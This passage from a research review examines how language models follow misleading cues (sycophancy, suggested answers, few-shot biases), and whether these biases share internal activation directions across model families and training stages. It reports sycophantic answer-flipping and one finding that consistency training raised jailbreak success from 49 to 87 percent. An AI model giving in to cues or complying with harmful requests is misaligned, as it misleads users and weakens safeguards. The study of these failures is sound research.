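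On Llama, rate matching and BCT reduced the other biases by about the same amount on average. On GPT-OSS, rate matching reduced them but BCT did not, mainly because BCT made the model follow Post Hoc cues more often. The model, the trained bias and the test questions were the same for both methods, so the difference came from how the model was trained.

Imran and colleagues used very hard questions, on which accuracy was about 25 percent or lower. Many of the answer switches they found were therefore from one wrong answer to another, which would not count as flips here. They also sampled only one answer per prompt, so some switches happened by chance.

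*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between failures that are much less alike. Applying BCT to Gemma-3-27B with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests, reduced sycophancy to 42 percent of its original level. BCT on conversations that made the model sound frustrated left sycophancy at 94 percent of its original level and raised the success rate of harmful requests from 49 to 87 percent.

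One proposed explanation is that training transfers when two failures need the same correction and can backfire when they need opposite ones. For example, a model that learns to keep engaging calmly under pressure may become less likely to refuse. This explanation is based on what the model should do in each case, and it doesn't require the failures to share an internal direction.

The jailbreak-trained model became less sycophantic even though it complied with slightly more harmful requests on the jailbreak test, 51 percent compared with 49 percent before training. The drop in sycophancy therefore can't be a side effect of successfully repairing a jailbreak mechanism.

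Gautam and colleagues also compared how different kinds of consistency training shifted the activations of a smaller Gemma model. Three methods that match internal states moved the activations in similar directions. BCT moved them in an unrelated direction in the attention and feed-forward blocks, and in a partly opposite direction in deeper layers. Training can reduce a failure by moving activations in different directions, so better behaviour after training does not identify the direction responsible for the failure.

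### A shared direction or a habit of ignoring cues

Training could weaken both Suggested Answer and Post Hoc whether or not they act through the same axis. If both cues push the hidden state along one axis, training might make the later layers respond half as strongly to it. If the cues act through separate axes, training might teach the model to give less weight to any text outside the question and its options.

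*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) provides the best evidence for a learned habit. The researchers trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to resist the Suggested Answer bias, using BCT, rate matching, a method that matches activations and one that matches attention patterns. All four methods reduced that bias but had less effect on five others. On Llama, BCT lowered the average flip rate for those five by only 0.05 percentage points.

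Some apparent transfer came from a preference for one answer letter. After rate matching, Gemma answered D on 54 percent of uncued questions. A model that favours D will seem to resist a cue that suggests A, B or C, even if the bias hasn't changed. After adjusting for this preference, rate matching improved Gemma on the other biases about as much as BCT did, but it still clearly outperformed BCT on Llama.

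Cues that suggested the right answer lost about as much influence as those that suggested a wrong one. The researchers took questions that the model got wrong without help and suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. Depending on the method, the rate of following the right suggestion fell by between 2 points less and 7 points more than the rate of following the wrong one.

This result rules out a change limited to wrong answers, but not a shared direction. If one direction carries the influence of every suggestion, weakening the model's response to that direction would also make correct suggestions less helpful.

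The position of the cue distinguishes the explanations better. All training cues came before the question. The improvement was usually large when test cues came before the answer options and much smaller when they came after. When the cue was at the end of the prompt, the two methods that match internal states removed less than a tenth of the flips. If training had mainly weakened a shared direction close to the model's answer, moving the cue should have mattered less. The main exception was Llama trained with rate matching, whose improvement depended much less on position.

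Gupta, Zhang and Jin also reset the attention heads that *Many Biases, One Circuit* had identified. This corrected 60 to 91 percent of the cue-induced errors that remained after training, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12 percent. When they copied attention layers from the trained models into the originals, most of the improvement for the two internal-state methods came from layers before those heads. The training seems to have reduced what reached the shared heads while leaving the heads in use.

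A direct test would train Qwen and Llama against Suggested Answer with the same method and prompts, then measure Squares. If transfer depends on a shared direction, Squares should fall much more in Qwen, where the two directions are close, than in Llama, where they are almost perpendicular. If training instead teaches a general habit of ignoring cues, Squares should fall by similar proportions in both models, provided the training works equally well on Suggested Answer in both. Placing the Squares examples where the training cues had been would avoid a difference in position that could determine the result.

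## Repeating the test across model families and training stages

Four of the biases have an average pairwise cosine of 0.63 in Qwen, which suggests that they share most of a direction, but only 0.07 in Llama, which suggests that they share almost nothing. A result from either model alone would therefore not hold for language models in general.

To repeat the test, researchers give every model the same prompts but label them using that model's own flips. Qwen's labels would be of little use for Llama, because the two models flip on different questions. Researchers then compute the directions and the cosines between them inside each model, and compare only the cosines across models.

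The retained questions still differ between models (for example, 11,290 pairs for Mistral and 16,458 for Gemma). Using only questions that all five models answer correctly would remove this difference but leave smaller groups.

### The five-family comparison

Gupta and colleagues tested Qwen's four-bias cluster (Suggested Answer, Distractor Fact, Wrong Few-Shot and Spurious Few-Shot Squares) in one model from each family. The table gives their average cosines inside and outside the set, the Mann–Whitney p-values and the set's rank among all sets of four biases. The last column, calculated for this report, is the rank divided by the number of sets.

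| Model | Inside | Outside | Mann–Whitney p | Rank | Rank as a p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.17 | 2.5 × 10⁻³⁸ | 1 of 35 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.0012 | 3 of 15 | 0.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 6 of 35 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 19 of 35 | 0.54 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 8 of 15 | 0.53 |

Gupta and colleagues describe the cluster as weak but significant in Gemma and Mistral. They calculated the p-values as if overlapping pairs of sources were independent, which exaggerates the evidence, as it did for Qwen. The ranks don't have this problem, and they give much weaker evidence. An arbitrary set of four sources would rank third or better out of 15 about 20 percent of the time, and sixth or better out of 35 about 17 percent of the time.

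The cluster came from Qwen's data, so a fair test has to use the other four models. Combining the p-values for their four ranks with Fisher's method gives 0.32, so there is no good evidence that the cluster recurs in other families. A weaker version might still exist, because ranking among so few sets is not a sensitive test.

The lack of a cluster doesn't mean that the biases are separate. OLMo has no cluster, but its cosines are higher than Mistral's both inside and outside the set. The test only measures whether these four biases resemble each other more than the remaining pairs do. If every pair of biases had a cosine of 0.9, the averages inside and outside the set would be equal and the test would find no cluster.

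The average over all pairs of sources with different biases is about 0.34 for Qwen, 0.27 for both Gemma and OLMo, 0.16 for Mistral and 0.07 for Llama. By this measure, OLMo belongs with Gemma, although Gupta and colleagues group it with Llama as a model without significant overlap. Their broader conclusion that overlap varies between models is better supported than their claim about which models have the cluster.

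### Other explanations for the differences

The models also flip at different rates, which could affect the overlap. The share of retained pairs that flip is 24 percent in Qwen, 32 in Gemma, 47 in Llama, 50 in Mistral and 65 in OLMo. The gap between the cosines inside and outside the set tends to shrink as this share rises, with a rank correlation of −0.9.

Shared question difficulty, which could inflate Qwen's overlap, would produce this pattern. But the pattern comes from five models and was not predicted in advance. It also doesn't explain the overall averages, since OLMo flips most often and still has as much overlap as Gemma. A direct test would be to weaken the cues given to Llama until it flips as rarely as Qwen, then recompute the cosines.

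Sample size does not explain why Llama has less overlap than Qwen. Across the 24 sources for the six main biases, the smaller of the flipped and resisted groups has a median of 129 prompts in Llama and 110 in Qwen. Llama's directions are noisier mainly because its flipped and resisted prompts are harder to tell apart, but a large gap in overlap remained after correcting for that noise.

Applying the same correction to Gemma, Mistral and OLMo would require the cosines between each bias's own datasets. The earlier control for answer letters gives a rough idea of how reliable the directions are in each model. The letter-balanced directions had an average cosine of 0.91 with the originals in Llama and Qwen, 0.84 in Gemma, 0.73 in Mistral and 0.72 in OLMo. The lower values could come from noise or from a stronger preference for particular letters. If the cause is noise, the true overlap in OLMo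 is higher than 0.27.

The study also tests only one model of 7 to 9 billion parameters per family, so a difference between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B may not hold for Qwen and Llama models in general. Baez and colleagues also found much more overlap in a Gemma model than in Llama-3.1-8B, but they used a newer and larger Gemma. Kumar and Chopra found that removing the authority direction from Gemma-4, which is newer still, had little effect. To show that families matter, researchers would need to test several sizes and versions from each developer and find that results are more similar within families than between them.

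### Base models before alignment tuning

A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers then use alignment tuning to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions. If the biases overlap only after this tuning, the tuning probably caused the overlap.

Gupta and colleagues gave each family's base model the same prompts as its tuned version. They report that four of the five base models produced between 0.2 and 3.9 percent as many flips as the tuned versions. But the base models also retained far fewer pairs, so it is fairer to compare rates, calculated here from the published counts:

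| Model | Base: flipped pairs | Base: retained pairs | Base: flip rate | Tuned: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 11 | 3,173 | 0.3% | 47% |
| Gemma | 62 | 3,987 | 1.6% | 32% |
| Mistral | 95 | 1,437 | 6.6% | 50% |
| OLMo | 280 | 3,707 | 7.6% | 65% |
| Qwen | 5,580 | 10,248 | 54% | 24% |

On this measure, Mistral's base model flips 13 percent as often as its tuned version, rather than 1.7 percent. The increase after tuning is still large in four families.

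Low flip rates may not mean that these base models resist cues. A model that always answered A would be right on about a quarter of four-option questions and would never flip. Gupta and colleagues note that base models rarely produced a readable answer letter when the prompt contained a misleading argument, and OLMo's base model has no retained pairs for Distractor Argument. Qwen's base model retains by far the most pairs and is the only one that flips often. The other four might flip more if the prompts suited them better. Counting how often each base model chooses each letter would be a simple first check.

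Gupta and colleagues suggest a different explanation for Qwen, though they say their comparison can't test it. Qwen's developers used earlier instruction-tuned Qwen models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it, so the base model may have learned assistant-like behaviour before tuning. Tuning still made Qwen more resistant to a fabricated earlier answer, which flips 95 percent of retained pairs in the base model and 28 percent in the tuned version.

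### Looking for the directions in base models

Most base models almost never flip, so Gupta and colleagues used each tuned model's labels instead, as in their check for question difficulty. They tested whether the base model's hidden states separated the two groups of prompts better with the cue than without it.

In the four families other than Qwen, the cue raised the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.09. The increase was significant in Llama, Gemma and OLMo. In Qwen, the AUROC was 0.03 lower with the cue, not a significant difference. In the tuned models, the directions scored 0.20 to 0.31 above random directions. The two ranges are not directly comparable, because the first subtracts the effect of the questions and the second does not.

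Averaged over the four families, the cue raised AUROC by 0.17 for Suggested Answer and changed it by −0.02 to +0.05 for the other biases. The base models therefore seem to represent an explicit guess in a way that predicts whether the tuned model will follow it, even though they rarely follow it themselves.

The base and tuned directions had average cosines of 0.04 to 0.10 in the four families and 0.19 in Qwen. They can be compared because tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the coordinates should still largely correspond. But directions that barely separate the prompts are probably noisy, and noise lowers their cosines, so the low values are only weak evidence that tuning created new directions.

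These results don't show whether the biases overlapped before tuning. Qwen's base model has enough flipped answers to measure the overlap, although steering along its directions recovers only 5.5 percent of them, compared with 20.1 percent in the tuned model. If the base model's cosine matrix already contained the four-bias cluster, alignment tuning could not have created it.

### OLMo-2's intermediate stages

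OLMo's developers released checkpoints from several stages of its training, which helps narrow down when the model becomes susceptible. After pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to imitate example answers. The next stage trains it on preferences between answers, and the last one rewards answers that a program verifies as correct.

Gupta and colleagues repeated their analysis at each stage, using the flips from that stage. The flip rate rose from 5.3 percent in the base model to 57.7 percent after SFT. The 5.3 percent is probably lower than the 7.6 percent in the table because it includes questions on which the cue pushed the model to some other wrong answer. The mean AUROC on held-out datasets was already 0.755 after SFT, compared with 0.759 in the final model, and the SFT directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 with the final ones.

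In OLMo, most of the change occurred by the end of SFT, and later training largely preserved the directions. SFT also teaches a model to answer in the requested format, so the doubt about unreadable base-model answers applies here too. The result comes from a single line of models, a limitation noted in the paper. Computing the cosines between biases at each stage would show whether SFT also made OLMo's biases overlap.

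### Social biases in Llama 2

*Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering* (Lu and Rimsky, 2024) measured this kind of change directly for social biases. It compared directions for gender, racial and religious bias in Llama 2 7B Chat and its base model. To find each direction, Lu and Rimsky wrote questions with one stereotypical and one anti-stereotypical answer, then subtracted the average activations for one kind of answer from those for the other. This method does not depend on flips, so it also works in a base model.

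The gender and race directions had a cosine of about 0.8 in the chat model and a clearly lower one in the base model. The other two pairs of biases showed the same pattern. The base model's cosines also tended to fall in later layers, while the chat model's stayed fairly stable.

Lu and Rimsky suggest that tuning taught the model to treat different social biases as a single category of things to refuse. Their evidence is that all three bias directions had negative cosines with a refusal direction. But a refusal component shared by two bias directions adds only the product of their cosines with the refusal direction to the cosine between them. If each were −0.5, it would add 0.25, and explaining the full 0.8 cosine between the biases would require values of about −0.9. Projecting out the refusal direction and recomputing the cosines would measure its contribution.

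The steering results don't fit this explanation neatly either. Adding a bias direction made the chat model refuse, although the negative cosine between the bias and refusal directions predicts the opposite. When the researchers also subtracted the refusal direction, the race direction produced gender and religious stereotypes as well as racial ones. This suggests that the biases share something, but the paper gives only example responses for these results, not measured rates.

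The study shows that overlap can differ between a base model and its tuned version, but its results don't predict how much cue-induced biases overlap. Llama 3.1 is also a tuned Llama model, and its cue-induced biases have the lowest average overlap of the five families.

### Models trained to reason

Further training can also change whether steering works. *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* (Liu and Sreedhar, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model with the same architecture trained on written reasoning from a larger model. Both models answered 470 questions designed to provoke errors such as neglecting base rates. Llama gave the tempting wrong answer on 33.2 percent of them and the reasoning model on 25.5 percent.

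They then steered both models along linear-probe directions on the three categories where the models were most vulnerable. Llama gave tempting answers 31 to 69 percent of the time, depending on the strength and sign of the steering. In the reasoning model, the rate varied by only 5 percentage points and did not change steadily with strength, even though a probe could still detect the bias.

The reasoning model may control its answer in a different way, or the steering may have been too weak. In follow-up tests around the final answer, steering again had no effect, but it also barely changed the model's predictions on the prompt. Liu and Sreedhar limit their claim to steering of a fixed strength and do not rule out that better-calibrated methods would work. As with Gemma-4, a failed cross-steering test in such a model would be weak evidence that two biases are separate.

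Liu and Sreedhar found that even within one model, Qwen-3-8B, directions did not transfer between the prompt formats used with reasoning on and with reasoning off. Researchers comparing model families therefore need to keep the prompt format constant and report whether the models reason before answering.

### Why raw cosines between models mean little

So far, every comparison between families has used overlaps measured inside each model. Huang and colleagues instead compared a bias's direction in Llama-3.3-70B with the same bias's direction in Qwen2.5-72B and found an average cosine of 0.01. Probes trained on one model were 49.7 percent accurate on the other, which is no better than guessing. Huang and colleagues conclude that the representations are specific to each model.

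But two models could represent a bias in the same way and still produce these results. In the earlier example, the guess direction was (0.6, 0.8) and the fabricated-answer direction was (1, 0). A copy of that model could store the two coordinates in the opposite order, with its weights rearranged to match. It would give exactly the same answers, but its directions would be (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1).

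The cosine between the original's fabricated-answer direction and the copy's is 0, even though the models differ only in the reordering. Within each model, the cosine between the directions for the two biases is 0.6, because the reordering doesn't change overlap measured inside a single model.

Nothing makes separately trained models store the same information in the same coordinates. With thousands of coordinates, we should expect raw cosines near zero between their bias directions, whether or not the models represent the bias in the same way. The mismatch in coordinates is also enough to make a probe trained on one model fail on the other.

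Huang and colleagues also report that the two models' bias scores fell in similar ways as steering became stronger, with a correlation of 0.62 across 248 settings. They take this as a sign of shared functional organisation. However, random directions reduced bias about as much as the learned ones, so stronger steering may simply have degraded both models.

### Rotating one model's activations to match another's

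One remedy is to give two models the same prompts and find the rotation that best matches their hidden states. If the rows of $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the two models' hidden states for the same prompts, orthogonal Procrustes analysis finds

$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert H_1 R - H_2 \rVert^2$$

The same $R$ then converts directions from one model's coordinates to the other's. For the copied model above, $R$ would recover the swap, so matching directions would have a cosine of 1 after conversion.

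Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, used this method on language models that grade other models' answers. Each cue changes how an answer is presented but not its content, for example by adding a note that most reviewers disliked it. The three models have hidden states of different lengths, so the researchers first used a random projection to reduce each to 1,024 numbers. They then aligned the models on 500 questions and compared the directions for three cues:

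| Cue | Llama and Qwen | Llama and Gemma | Qwen and Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most reviewers disliked the answer | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| The answer has been carefully revised | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| The answer needs citations | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

Random directions would typically have cosines within about 0.03 of zero, while repeated estimates within one model had cosines above 0.91. Xu and colleagues conclude that the directions partly transfer between models.

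The method may understate the similarity. Each random projection discards most of a model's dimensions, and 500 questions can determine the rotation in at most 500 of the remaining 1,024. The within-model value of 0.91 does not account for this loss because it uses one projection throughout. Aligning a model with itself after two different random projections would give a better ceiling.

The results also don't show that the similarity is specific to each cue. The table compares only directions for the same cue, and Llama's direction for disliked answers might match Qwen's direction for missing citations almost as well. This is plausible because steering Llama's scores with another cue's direction had 39 to 45 percent of the effect of using the cue's own direction, compared with 9 to 16 percent for random directions. The models might therefore share a general response to added notes about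 quality.

### Describing directions by their relation to fixed prompts

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, avoid fitting a rotation. They give every model the same 300 "anchor" prompts and describe a direction by its cosine with each anchor's hidden state, measured from the average anchor. If $a_i$ is the hidden state for anchor $i$ and $\bar a$ is the average, the new coordinates of a direction $v$ are

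$$u_i = \cos(v,\ a_i - \bar a), \qquad i = 1, \dots, 300$$

Each direction then has 300 coordinates, which have the same meaning in every model. Reordering a model's internal coordinates would reorder $v$ and the anchors in the same way, so each $u_i$ would stay the same.

They compared ten behaviours in five models, four of which Gupta and colleagues also tested. The fifth is Microsoft's Phi-4. These are the average cosines between models, with the rows for single behaviours calculated from the published pairs:

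| Behaviour | Among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi | Between Gemma and the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Gender bias | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Racial bias | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| All ten behaviours | 0.79 | 0.19 |

The high values among the first four models may be inflated, because Kim and Han chose each model's layer to maximise this agreement. Anchor coordinates also give more weight to directions along which the anchors vary most, which can make different directions look alike, as stretching one coordinate did in the two-number example.

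The directions also come from labelled prompts rather than a model's own flips. The toxicity direction compares toxic comments with news articles, so it could be similar across models because they represent the difference in topic similarly. The sycophancy prompts are better matched, but they do not compare cases where a model gave in with cases where it resisted.

Transfer tests provide some further support. Probes trained on the other models detected the sycophancy prompts almost perfectly in Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, and with an AUROC of 0.79 in Gemma. Kim and Han then steered Mistral with the average direction from four models, converted into Mistral's coordinates. Changing the steering strength from −5 to +5 raised Mistral's refusal rate by 22 percentage points, compared with 31 for Mistral's own direction and 3 for a random one. For gender and racial bias, neither the transferred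 directions nor Mistral's own produced a steady change.

Gemma's poor match is hard to interpret because Xu and colleagues found that a newer Gemma matched Llama and Qwen fairly well after rotation. The difference could come from the models, the behaviours or the methods. Running both methods on the same directions would help separate these explanations.

### Similar directions with different overlaps

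Llama and Qwen can have similar sycophancy directions in anchor coordinates even though their biases overlap very differently. The cosine between Suggested Answer and Wrong Few-Shot is 0.836 in Qwen, an angle of 33 degrees, and 0.099 in Llama, an angle of 84 degrees. Even after a perfect rotation between the models, the differences between their directions for the two biases would have to add up to at least the remaining 51 degrees. Each bias's direction could therefore differ by only about 25 degrees, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.90 between the models.

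A simpler comparison uses only the pattern of overlaps inside each model, so it needs no alignment. Among the six pairs of biases in the four-bias set, Distractor Fact and Suggested Answer have the highest cosine in both Qwen and Llama, and Suggested Answer and Wrong Few-Shot have the second highest. The rank correlation over all six pairs is 0.6, and a correlation at least this high would occur by chance about one time in eight. This is weak evidence that the two models order the pairs similarly, even though the amount of overlap differs greatly between them. Repeating the comparison with all 15 pairs of the six main biases in all five families would be a better test.
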